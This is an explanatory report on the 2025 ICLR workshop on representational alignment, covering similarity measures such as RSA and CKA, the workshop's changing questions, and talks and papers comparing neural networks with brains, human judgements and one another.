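# The Second Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re-Align) at ICLR 2025

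## What the workshop was and how its questions changed from 2024

The Second Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re-Align) was held in Singapore on 28 April 2025 as part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main annual machine learning conferences. Researchers from machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science met to discuss a question their fields share. When two intelligent systems, such as a person and an artificial neural network, take in the same things, how similar are the internal patterns they form, and what follows if they are similar? The first workshop was held in Vienna in May 2024. The second added a hackathon to the usual talks and papers.

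### Representations and how to compare them

A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a brain or a model encodes an input. When a person looks at a photograph of a dog, the pattern is the activity of many neurons in the visual parts of the brain. When a neural network processes the same photograph, the pattern is a long list of numbers, the activations of one of its layers. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same inputs in similar ways. This is close to the definition in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a position paper with 33 authors from all three fields. The idea is older than the name, and the paper lists half a dozen other labels for it, including "latent space alignment" and "representational similarity".

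Researchers compare how the brain and the network each relate the stimuli (the inputs shown to both) to one another. They can't compare the two patterns unit by unit, because no neuron in the brain corresponds to a particular unit in the network.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher shows two systems the same stimuli and, for each system, makes a table of the distances between its responses to each pair of stimuli. The researcher then correlates the two tables. A high correlation means that stimuli that produce similar responses in one system tend to produce similar responses in the other.

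An early application, which Muttenthaler and colleagues use as their running example, compared monkeys with people. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to macaques and people. They recorded from the macaques with electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects, and scanned the people with fMRI. Electrodes and scanners measure different quantities, but the tables made from their readings both had one row and one column per picture. The team could therefore correlate the tables, and found that the two species' representations aligned.

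Work on artificial networks often uses a different measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, which Simon Kornblith (later a speaker at the first Re-Align workshop) and colleagues brought into the field in 2019. It starts from tables of similarities instead of distances. In the common linear version, the entry for stimuli i and j is the dot product of the two lists of activations: multiply them number by number and add up. Call the two systems' tables K and L. The first step is to centre both, which means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column and adding back the mean of the whole table. Then multiply the centred tables K′ and L′ entry by entry, sum the products, and divide by the product of the tables' norms, a norm being the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

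CKA(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖)

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose one system encodes each stimulus with a single number: 1 for a dog, 1 for a wolf and −2 for a car. A second system uses 2, 1 and −3. Both sets already sum to zero, so centring changes nothing. The products of matching table entries sum to 81 and the tables' norms are 6 and 14, so CKA is 81/84, or about 0.96. The score is high because both systems place the animals near each other and the car far away. A third system has 1 for the dog, −1 for the wolf and 0 for the car. It separates the dog from the wolf, which the first system encodes identically, and its CKA with the first system is 0. Flipping every sign in the second system leaves its score against the first at 0.96, because the tables contain only the relations between stimuli.

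RSA and CKA are closely related. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), which the 2025 panellist Alex Williams co-wrote, treats them as two ways of comparing the same underlying tables, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) reports that a centred form of RSA is equivalent to CKA. In practice, they differ in their details. The classic form of RSA, for instance, uses a rank correlation, so only the order of the distances counts. Such details can change the score, which is one reason the 2025 organisers built a hackathon around measures.

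### Behaviour and values are separate matters

Behavioural alignment is agreement between two systems' outputs or choices, regardless of how the systems produce them. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that work very differently but return the same sorted list. Matching behaviour therefore doesn't prove that two systems have matching representations. A mismatch in behaviour is more informative, because it must come from a difference in the systems' representations, in how they turn representations into outputs, or in both.

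The two kinds of alignment also don't reliably rise together with skill. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which the better object-recognition models often agreed less with human judgements. They also cite a 2023 result by Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, who found a U-shaped relation between human alignment and how well models learn from a few examples. Models very close to people and models very far from them both did better than those in the middle, so more alignment was not always better.

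In AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, agreement between an AI system's goals and human values. Representational alignment doesn't guarantee this, since a model could group animals, tools and faces just as people do and still pursue ends that nobody wants. Muttenthaler and colleagues nevertheless think the two may be connected. Developers mostly judge and train a model's values through its outputs, for example by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. But good outputs during a test don't show whether the model will behave well elsewhere, and examining its representations might help. As evidence, they cite 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who found dimensions of a model's internal activity related to honesty and manipulated them to make honest behaviour more likely.

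That only weakly supports the larger hope. Zou and colleagues steered a model along dimensions of its own activity, which differs from making its representations more like a person's. Muttenthaler and colleagues say only that the strategy "hints" at benefits, and they also name two risks of greater alignment. People might find it harder to tell a model's output from a person's, and somebody has to choose which humans the model should resemble.

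### The position paper behind the workshop

The workshop developed around the position paper. All five organisers of the 2024 edition were among its authors, and they made it a goal of that first meeting to expand the paper with ideas from the discussion. The 2025 call for papers, Re-Align's *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2025), suggested but did not require that authors use the paper's terminology and formalism, and it welcomed critiques. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in October 2025, half a year after the workshop, with the first two authors in the opposite order.

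The framework itself is simple. A study of representational alignment involves five things that the researcher can choose:

- the data, meaning the stimuli;
- the two systems;
- the measurements taken from each, such as scanner readings or the activations of one layer;
- the embeddings, which are the representations as reconstructed from those measurements (in RSA, the tables of distances);
- the alignment function, which turns the two embeddings into a score.

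Studies of representational alignment usually have one of three aims. Measuring means finding out how similar two systems are. Bridging means mapping both into a shared space, as neuroscientists do when they pool scans from people whose brains differ in shape. Increasing means changing at least one system to make it more like the other, as when engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. This distinction helps in reading the workshop's calls for papers, because measuring and increasing alignment may need different tools. A rank correlation can describe how similar two systems are, but it is not differentiable, so standard training methods, which follow a gradient, cannot use it to make the systems more similar.

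### The day in Singapore

Six people organised the second workshop. Erin Grant, Lukas Muttenthaler and Ilia Sucholutsky stayed on from 2024. Brian Cheung, Dota Tianai Dong and Siddharth Suresh replaced Jascha Achterberg and Katherine Hermann. None of the three newcomers had signed the position paper, though Suresh had co-written papers for the first workshop.

Authors could submit technical or position papers, either short (up to five pages) or long (up to ten). The workshop took short papers partly because ICLR had just discontinued its own "Tiny Papers" track and required every workshop to accept short submissions instead. Authors also had to say whether their work belonged more to cognitive science, neuroscience or machine learning, to help the organisers find suitable reviewers. The deadline was 5 February 2025. The workshop was non-archival and welcomed unfinished work and work under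 review elsewhere, so the results in its papers may be preliminary.

The workshop ran from 9:00 to 17:30 Singapore time in the room Conference GHJ. ICLR lists the hours in Pacific time, which is 15 hours behind. The day opened with Grant and Dong's *Opening remarks* (2025). Suresh and Cheung's *Hackathon Tutorial* (2025) began at 14:30, and the hackathon activity probably filled the slot from 15:00. Invited talks, a poster session and breaks took up most of the rest. ICLR's *Second Workshop on Representational Alignment* lists six names for the closing panel at 16:30: Martin Schrimpf and Iris Groen, who compare neural networks with the brain and both gave invited talks; Alex Williams, who works on the mathematics of similarity measures; the cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Janet Wiles; and Dianbo Liu, a machine-learning researcher.

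The same page lists 28 papers, down from 36 on the page for the previous year, ICLR's *First Workshop on Representational Alignment*, so by this measure the workshop got a little smaller. ICLR's *Representational Alignment* (2026), the page for the following year's workshop, reports that submissions to ICLR on these topics rose from 303 in 2024 to 443 in 2025 and 688 in 2026 by the organisers' count, an average rise of 51% a year. The organisers do not explain on the page how they decided which papers were related. ICLR as a whole was also growing fast over those years, so the counts do not show whether the topic took a larger share of the conference.

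### What the organisers asked in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 call, Re-Align's *ICLR 2024 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2024), started from the machine-learning question of what makes a good representation. It treated the various answers as comparisons between an AI system and a "ground truth" system, usually people. In 2025 the organisers stopped using a ground truth system as the standard and treated natural and artificial intelligences equally. Their central theme was when and why systems come to have aligned representations, and how scientists and engineers can intervene on that alignment. The 2024 call listed six questions, and the 2025 call listed five.

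| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of alignment | No question | When and why does it arise? (central theme) |
| Measurement | How can we measure alignment? | What have current measures taught us about computation, and what should we try next? How can we make measures more robust and general? |
| Shared strategies | Can alignment tell us whether AI systems solve tasks as humans do? | To what extent does alignment indicate shared computational strategies? |
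| Intervention | How can we increase or decrease the alignment of an AI system? | How can we do so systematically, among biological and artificial systems? (also in the central theme) |
| Consequences | What are they, good, neutral or bad? | What follows, good or bad, from raising or lowering alignment? |
| Behaviour and values | How does representational alignment connect to behavioural and value alignment? | Part of the question about consequences |
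| Dealings between systems | How does alignment affect the ability to compete, cooperate and communicate? | No question |

The new question in the right-hand column is the one about causes. Intervention was already on the 2024 list, but in 2025 it became part of the theme and was extended to biological systems. Behaviour and values were also on the 2024 list, where they were if anything more prominent, as a separate question with an explicit reference to AI safety.

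Measurement had a larger place in the 2025 workshop than in 2024, even though the 2025 theme was causes and intervention. It accounted for two of the five questions, up from one of six, and the organisers also ran a hackathon, which they justified by the lack of agreement on which measure best identifies similarity between systems. Intervention depends on measurement, because an engineer trying to raise alignment needs a way to score it. If two reasonable measures give conflicting results on whether an intervention worked, the engineer learns little.

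The workshop also made its question about shared strategies more careful, asking how far alignment reveals them rather than whether it can. Muttenthaler and colleagues give a good reason for this caution. In ordinary photographs an object's shape and texture go together, so a person who relies mostly on shape and a network that relies mostly on texture may look well aligned until they are tested on pictures in which shape and texture conflict. A high alignment score on one set of stimuli is therefore weak evidence that two systems work the same way.

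The organisers dropped one subject entirely, which was how alignment affects the ability of two systems to compete, cooperate and communicate. Relevant research was available. The position paper describes an fMRI study in which a listener's brain activity aligned with a speaker's only when the listener understood the story, and another study in which mismatched word meanings predicted failures of communication between people. The organisers gave no reason for leaving the question out, but they may have done so to make room for the new ones.

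Collaboration and communication returned a year later in the call for the next workshop, Re-Align's *ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2026), this time as domains in which to test whether a system can redeploy its representations for new demands. These tests belong to "downstream behavior", one of the workshop's two focus areas. The other, "neural control", concerns when alignment allows researchers to intervene on what a system does. The organisers write that the series now "pivots" from how to measure alignment to what one can conclude from it, and their new question is "what can we do with alignment?" (ICLR's page calls this workshop Re⁴-Align, although it was the third at ICLR, because the number three had gone to Cheung, Dong and colleagues' *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)* (2025), held in August 2025 at CCN, a conference on computational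 neuroscience.) Dong and Suresh remained as organisers and Stephanie Fu joined them, but none of the founding organisers was on the list.

The organisers date the turn from measuring alignment to using it to 2026, which places the 2025 edition in the earlier phase. The 2025 theme fits that account only in part, because intervening on alignment already goes beyond measuring it. At least one speaker in Singapore also anticipated the change. Schrimpf argued in *Representations with a Purpose* that representational alignment is ultimately a means to an end.

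## The invited talks and the papers that compared models with brains and people

Two of the invited talks in Singapore were about neural networks as models of the brain. Martin Schrimpf, who runs a laboratory at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, spoke about what such models are useful for, and Iris Groen spoke about how narrow the evidence for them is.

### Brain-Score and the performance trend

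Schrimpf's talk started from Brain-Score, an open platform that scores AI models on how well they match data from brains and behaviour. It has more than 100 benchmarks. Researchers have run thousands of models on it since 2017, according to a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview with Schrimpf, *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain*.

Its best-known neural benchmark uses regression rather than RSA or CKA. Researchers record how neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex respond to a set of images, and run the same images through a network. For each layer, they find the weighted sums of unit activations that best match the neurons' responses. They then take the best layer and check how well it predicts the responses to new images.

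Schrimpf reports "a consistent trend" across many such comparisons, in which the better a model performs its task, the more its representations resemble the brain's. The task is categorising objects for vision models and predicting the next word for language models. If the trend had no limit, improvements in AI would keep giving neuroscientists better models of the brain.

In vision, models that recognize objects more accurately match the brain better only up to a point. In the same month as the workshop, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined Brain-Score's results for inferotemporal cortex. Scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, until models reached about 70%. The best models at that level explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses, and more accurate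 models did worse.

People submit models to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, often without saying how they built them, so Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of models from a public library with standardised code. Of these, 111 (30%) matched human accuracy at recognising objects and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched inferotemporal cortex only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the less accurate models, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better neural alignment. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices that the team examined, including size, architecture and training data, explained the differences in alignment.

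A third comparison suggests a reason. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. The team compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The closest network accounted for about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks diverged from people, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

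These results contradict only part of Schrimpf's claim. They don't concern language models, and the trend holds for vision models of low and middling accuracy. More training can also still help, since Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues found that vision models came to match some parts of the brain only with considerably more training data. But by the time of the talk, the trend had already failed as a guide to finding better models of the visual brain.

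Linsley and colleagues trained some networks to classify images while keeping their decision maps close to the human ClickMe maps. This "harmonization" significantly improved the networks' match with inferotemporal neurons, and the researchers don't conclude that neural networks are the wrong kind of model.

All three also worked on *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (Feng, Linsley and colleagues), one of the workshop's accepted papers. It deals with adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image, too small for people to notice, that make a network misclassify it. The paper addresses a trade-off between resisting such attacks and being aligned with people. *Adversarial alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint from the team, explains the idea. An attacker can fool a robust network only with large, visible changes, but those changes may still fall on parts of the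 picture that people ignore, which means that the network relies on the wrong features. Attacks on harmonized networks were both detectable and affected the features that people use, so a successful attack would be more likely to change what a person sees too.

Schrimpf makes a related claim in his abstract, that architectures based on brain anatomy improve both brain alignment and adversarial robustness. That may be true of particular architectures, but *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a large comparison of vision models, found only a weak correlation between alignment and robustness on average. A few alignment benchmarks were strong indicators of robustness.

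### Two uses for brain-like models

Schrimpf used two projects to illustrate the thesis that alignment is a means to an end. The first predicts how direct brain stimulation affects perception, which could eventually help researchers design visual prostheses for blind people.

An ordinary network can't make such predictions, because an electrode affects the cells near its tip and the network's units have no positions. Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions*, used topographic networks, whose units are laid out on a simulated sheet of cortex and encouraged during training to respond like their neighbours. The team added modules that translate an electric current, or a drug or light that suppresses neurons, into changes in the units' activity. They set the modules' parameters from recordings of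 neurons, without fitting them to behaviour. The model reproduced all five findings that the team took from earlier experiments on monkeys, such as the effect of stimulation on how the animals classify faces. With a random layout of units, it reproduced only one.

Those findings were already known, and the model only had to get their qualitative pattern right. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, a study that Schrimpf co-supervised and that appeared six months after the workshop, set a harder test. Two macaques with electrodes in inferotemporal cortex looked at 4,000 images, and the team found the position on the model's sheet where a simulated electrode grid gave the most similar responses. For each electrode they then generated sequences of seven images, which varied gradually along the dimension that the site responds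 to. The monkeys had to match images to one end of the sequence or the other. The model predicted how far a current would bias their choices, using this formula for the change in a unit's activity at distance d from the electrode:

Δr(d) = min(r₀ + γf, 200) · exp(−d/λ)

Here r₀ is a baseline firing rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the frequency of the pulses, and γ converts pulses into extra spikes. The cap of 200 prevents unrealistically high activity. The length λ grows with the current, and the effect at a distance of λ is about 37% of its value at the electrode.

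In the first experiment, the predicted and actual shifts in behaviour correlated at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but overall, stimulation did not significantly bias the monkeys' choices in the intended direction. The second experiment had more candidate sites but only one monkey, because the other's electrodes had deteriorated. The choices shifted in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the model no longer predicted which sites would have larger effects (r = 0.09). A prosthesis designer would want both a significant shift and a model that predicts its size, and neither experiment showed both. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had no time to test randomly selected sites and images. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the shift in the second experiment was due to the model's guidance.

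Schrimpf's second project uses language models to choose stimuli for brain scans. The abstract doesn't cite a paper, but its description fits *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), which Schrimpf co-wrote. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The team then fitted a regression to predict the average response of the brain's language areas from the activations in one layer of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. On sentences not used to fit the regression, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38. Noise in the data limited any model to about 0.56.

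The team then ran about 1.8 million sentences through the model and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. Three new people read them in the scanner. Responses to the first group were 85.7% higher than to ordinary sentences, and responses to the second were 97.5% lower. In a further experiment, four other people read the sentences grouped by type, and their responses were 12.9% higher for the first group and 56.6% lower for the second.

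This is much better evidence than the monkey experiments provide, because the predictions held for new sentences and new people. The high-response sentences tended to be strange ("Turin loves me not, nor will.") and the low-response ones plain ("We were sitting on the couch."). Further analysis found that surprise and grammatical well-formedness were key influences on the response. The team had less success creating new sentences by altering random ones step by step to change the predicted response. They could raise actual responses by 57% but couldn't lower them, probably because many of the results read like lists of words.

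### What a good prediction leaves open

Quanta Magazine asked Schrimpf how one knows that a match between a model and a brain isn't superficial, which is a version of the workshop's question about shared strategies. Schrimpf compared such a match to finding similar activity in two human brains, and added that vision and language models keep getting closer to the best match the data allow.

The analogy is limited because two people have much the same anatomy and development, which gives us good reason, even before scanning them, to think that similar activity comes from similar processing. A neural network shares neither with people, so the argument depends entirely on the similarity of its activity. If the best vision models explain only half of the variance in inferotemporal cortex, they are also some way below the ceiling on at least one benchmark.

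Regression can also put heavy weights on the few units that help and ignore the rest, so a network can score well even if most of its activity corresponds to nothing in the brain. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar raised this issue in a talk listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* session. Researchers mostly test how well networks predict neurons, and often overlook how well neurons predict networks. In *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI responses*, McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2024) found that encoding models were highly vulnerable to tiny adversarial changes to the images, and that these changes revealed differences between models that predictive accuracy had missed.

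These comparisons can show that a model predicts a brain area's responses to new stimuli. That is enough for choosing sentences to show people in a scanner, but designers of a prosthesis also need to know what will happen when they intervene in the brain. The random-layout control shows that the arrangement of the model's units matters for predicting the effects of intervention. But even a model that predicts every effect correctly could be computing something different from the brain, because different mechanisms can produce the same effects.

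### Beyond pictures of single objects

In *Representational alignment between DNNs and the brain*, Groen (2025) objected that most evidence of alignment between networks and people comes from brain responses to static, isolated objects, whereas everyday vision deals with complex scenes that change over time. A network could match brain responses to a photograph of a chair and still be a bad model of how someone sees a room while walking through it.

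Groen proposed moving to scenes, video and brain-guided image generation. *One hundred neural networks and brains watching videos*, by Christina Sartzetaki, Gemma Roig, Cees Snoek and Groen, extended the usual comparison of models with brains from still images to video. It appeared at the main ICLR conference that year.

Brain-guided image generation changes the experiment more radically because researchers no longer decide in advance which categories to test. They train a model to predict how strongly a brain area responds to any image, then use an image generator to produce pictures with very high predicted responses and look at what those pictures have in common. This addresses a weakness of alignment scores. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that overall similarity between a network and a brain reveals little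 about what exactly either responds to.

*In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (2025) applied a version of the method to the whole brain and found areas that respond preferentially to combinations of quite different concepts. It validated these findings only on the model, not with new scans. If the model is wrong about an area, the generated pictures will be wrong too, so for now the findings are hypotheses for future fMRI experiments. Tuckute and colleagues did test their sentences with new scans.

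### Comparing models with people's judgements

Other accepted papers compared models with people's similarity judgements, which cost less to collect than brain scans. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used an existing set of word triplets in which people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The team dropped ties, which left 2,539 triplets, each with at least 17 judgements. They then put the same words through 32 language models and counted, for each layer, how often the word whose representation was closer to the third word's was also the one most people chose.

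In their best layers, several models agreed with the majority 82% of the time, as often as the average person did. Size made no consistent difference. One of the models that reached 82%, OpenELM with 450 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. Training models to follow instructions often helped, and it raised the smallest Qwen model from 66% to 80%.

The team also simply asked the instruction-trained models which word was closer. Here size mattered a great deal:

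| Model (parameters) | Agreement of representations | Agreement of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 82% | 83% |

Guessing would give 50%. The smallest models thus have representations that fit human judgements well, but their answers don't reflect those representations. This is a clear case of representational alignment without behavioural alignment, so testing a small model only by asking it questions can underestimate what it has learned.

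Even with "human-level" agreement, a model can make different judgements from people. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in the representations of all the models without instruction training. The relative distances between words in a model also correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how strongly people agreed with each other, so the models were poor at capturing how divided people were.

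Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues (2025) asked in *Geometry matters* whether RSA itself can miss such differences. They used data from 2,710 people who had picked the odd one out of three faces at a time, drawn from a set of 100. Some saw still, frontal views (the 2D condition) and others saw rotating heads (the 3D condition). The team compared these judgements with VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, and with versions of it trained to predict people's choices. The trained versions predicted the choices about equally well in both conditions, scoring 0.72 in 2D and 0.69 in 3D after correction for noise.

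RSA usually takes the straight-line distance between each pair of stimuli. Torbati and colleagues instead linked each face to its nearest neighbours and calculated a curvature for every link:

κ = 1 − W/d

Here d is the distance between two linked faces, and W is the average distance that mass must move to get from the neighbourhood of one to the neighbourhood of the other. If the two faces belong to the same tight cluster, their neighbourhoods overlap, so W is small and the curvature is positive. If the link is a bridge between clusters, W can exceed d, which makes the curvature negative. The next step, Ricci flow, repeatedly replaces the length of each link with d − κd, which equals W by the first formula, so links within clusters shrink and bridges stretch. The team then measured distances along the shortest paths through the resulting network and correlated the tables of distances as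 in ordinary RSA.

In 2D, the new distances gave a correlation of 0.63 between people and the trained network. In 3D, they gave 0.33, although straight-line distances still gave 0.54. Torbati and colleagues conclude that the network matched people's choices in 3D without learning the structure behind them, and that standard RSA largely missed this. The network lost the clear grouping of female faces seen in the human data.

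The lost grouping is good evidence, but the drop in correlation alone is not, because a noisier measure would also give lower correlations. One supporting claim, that in 3D the two networks are closer to each other than either is to people, conflicts with the paper's own figures. On one measure of distance between curvature patterns, the trained network is equally far from people and from the original network (both 0.07). On the other, it is closer to people (1.69) than to the original network (1.79). Training on 3D judgements therefore seems to have moved the network some way towards people, though less far than in 2D.

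## The papers that compared artificial networks with one another

Six of the accepted papers compared or connected artificial networks. Researchers can read every activation in these networks, retrain any part and move activity from one network into another, whereas those who compare a network with a brain work from noisy recordings and can rarely intervene. ICLR's page lists the accepted papers by author, without titles, so the papers by Lee, Tjandrasuwita and Masry and their colleagues can be linked to the workshop only by their authors' names.

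### Do networks trained for the same task converge?

Universality is the view that different systems converge on much the same representations. If it held strictly for networks with the same task, understanding how one network works would teach us about all the others. In their 2022 paper "If you've trained one you've trained them all", Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed a weaker version, that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks become highly similar whatever their architecture or random starting point. Much of their evidence came from CKA scores, and all of it from ImageNet.

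Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the claim on three sets of images: ImageNet, a 100-class subset called ImageNet100, and CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures. They used up to seven designs of convolutional network, which builds up its representation from local patterns in the image. They made networks robust by training them on attacked images, with a limit ε on the size of the attack. A higher ε makes a network more robust but usually less accurate.

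The paper compared representations in the last layer before the classifier, using four measures: CKA; Procrustes, which rotates one set of representations to fit the other and measures the remaining distance; the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks; and a measure of differences in topology. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures, so the original finding was not an artefact of CKA. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only the neighbour overlap was significantly correlated with robustness.

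The networks' predictions did not converge even on ImageNet. As robustness rose, pairs of networks agreed less often about the class of an ordinary image. Some of this fall is expected, because robust networks make more mistakes and can make different ones. ResNet-18's accuracy drops from 69.8% to 53.1% at the highest robustness, and Wide ResNet-50-4's from 77.9% to 69.7%. For this pair, the lowest possible agreement therefore falls from about 48% to 23%, and the highest from 92% to 83%. Klabunde and colleagues note in an appendix that agreement increased relative to the possible range, but they give this little weight because the bottom of the range is unrealistic. The increase is still a reason to conclude only that robust networks fail to converge in their behaviour, not that robustness makes them behave less alike.

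To find out how similar representations can lead to different predictions, the team first checked whether the representations differed on just those images that the networks classified differently, and found that they didn't. At the highest robustness, three of the four measures gave higher similarity for these images than for the others. The fourth, neighbour overlap, was lower by less than one neighbour.

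That left the classifier, the final layer that turns a representation into a choice of class. The team replaced it and trained only the new layer. The new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original ones had, and even more than those of ordinary networks, except in some pairs involving ResNet-18. They were less accurate, though, and lost some robustness. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that representations may settle late in training, which would leave the original classifiers too little time to converge. But they trained the new classifiers on ordinary images instead of attacked ones, which could account for some of the increase in agreement.

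A further test supports part of Jones's claim. The team altered a picture step by step until a network represented it almost like a target picture from another class. The altered picture contains the features of the target that this network uses, so a network that relies on other features should respond to it differently. On these altered pictures, representations were more similar across more robust networks for all three datasets. Robust networks therefore seem to rely on more similar features, even though they respond differently to ordinary images.

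*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) studied the vectors language models use to encode tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, which the model starts its processing from, and an unembedding, which the model uses at the end to score how likely that token is to come next. Many models use the same vectors for both.

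The team compared models of different sizes within the GPT2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they made a table of similarities between 20,000 tokens and then correlated the tables, which is essentially RSA. Most correlations were high, but the Gemma models matched poorly. In the larger Llama models, which have separate embeddings and unembeddings, only the unembeddings matched.

They also reconstructed each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and found that most tokens needed similar weights in different models. Then they counted how many dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In a medium-sized GPT2, the count was 508 for the token "56", whose closest neighbours were other numbers, and 626 for the fragment "acial", which had a jumble of neighbours. For random vectors it was about 605. A token's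 count in one model tended to predict its count in another within the GPT2 and Llama families, but again not within Gemma.

Models in the same family split text into tokens the same way and, Lee and colleagues assume, share much of their training data. Both similarities favour convergence, but the Gemma models still did not show it. The team did not compare models from different families.

### What a single score hides

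Two pairs of networks can have the same alignment score but share quite different things. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, therefore broke the score down into concepts. They studied four vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and keep a representation of each. All four had the same architecture but different training. One learned to classify labelled images, CLIP to match images with text, DINO to represent altered versions of an image consistently, and MAE to fill in missing parts. The method has six steps:

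1. Run a quarter of ImageNet's training images through a network and record, at each layer, its activity for one small region of each image. This gives a list of 768 numbers per image.
2. Compress the lists to at most 50 numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Look for dense clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds the number of clusters itself and sets aside isolated points as noise. Each cluster counts as a concept, such as "apples".
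4. Score every region from 0 to 1 on how strongly it belongs to each concept.
5. Take every pair of regions and compare how similar their scores are in one representation with how similar they are in the other. Subtract the average discrepancy from 1 to get the overall alignment.
6. Repeat the comparison with one concept from each representation at a time, to find out which concepts have a counterpart.

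If every region belongs fully to one concept, step 5 gives the Rand index, which is the share of region pairs that both representations group together or both separate. Suppose one network groups four regions as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Both put 1 with 2 and separate 4 from 1 and 2, but they differ on the other three pairs, so the index is 3/6, or 0.5. With many concepts, the index is high even for unrelated groupings because both separate most pairs. Two random groupings into 100 equal clusters would score about 0.98. Differences between scores are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

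Most earlier methods treat a concept as a straight direction in the space of activity. Vielhaben and colleagues let it take any curved shape, and tested this choice by assuming that a layer should align best with one next to it. For image regions, this held in 90% to 100% of layers with their method, depending on the network, compared with 45% to 100% with a common method based on straight directions. But the range was 81% to 100% with k-means, a simple clustering method that assumes round clusters, so the evidence for curved concepts is modest for image regions. The advantage was larger for the token that summarises the whole image.

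The four networks were more alike in their early layers than in their late ones. DINO and MAE, which learn without labels or text, were closest to each other. At layer six they shared concepts such as blurriness and zebra stripes, while others, such as a fountain-like texture, had no close match. Near the output, the network trained on labels had the least meaningful arrangement of concepts. For instance, the other three kept different dog concepts near one another. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that a classifier may benefit from pushing similar classes apart to avoid confusing them.

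This last finding is less certain. The team judged the arrangement largely by looking at maps of the concepts, and UMAP represented the late layers of the label-trained network least faithfully. The comparison also covered only four networks, and CLIP differs from the others in its data as well as its training task. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, Vielhaben and colleagues write a little more cautiously that supervision "tends to reduce" semantic organisation.

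### When alignment predicts performance

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung (one of the workshop's organisers) and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models become larger and more capable, even if one has learned only from images and another only from text. Their evidence was that alignment between vision and language models rose with size and performance. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) examined when this relationship holds.

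Their answer depends on how much information two modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) share. The team generated artificial data in two modalities, which had some features in common and some unique to each. The correct label always depended on the same number of features, but the team varied how many of these were unique to one modality. They also passed the second modality through a nonlinear transformation that changed its form without losing information. Then they trained a separate network on each modality and compared the two networks with CKA.

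The highest alignment that any pair of networks reached fell as the label depended on more unique features. Deeper networks could compensate for the change of form when most of the relevant information was shared, but not when much of it was unique. Alignment correlated strongly with performance when all the information was shared, but the correlation fell towards zero as unique information increased, and was sometimes negative. Greater depth was associated with better performance throughout. A network can thus improve without becoming more aligned, because part of what it needs to learn is absent from the other network's data.

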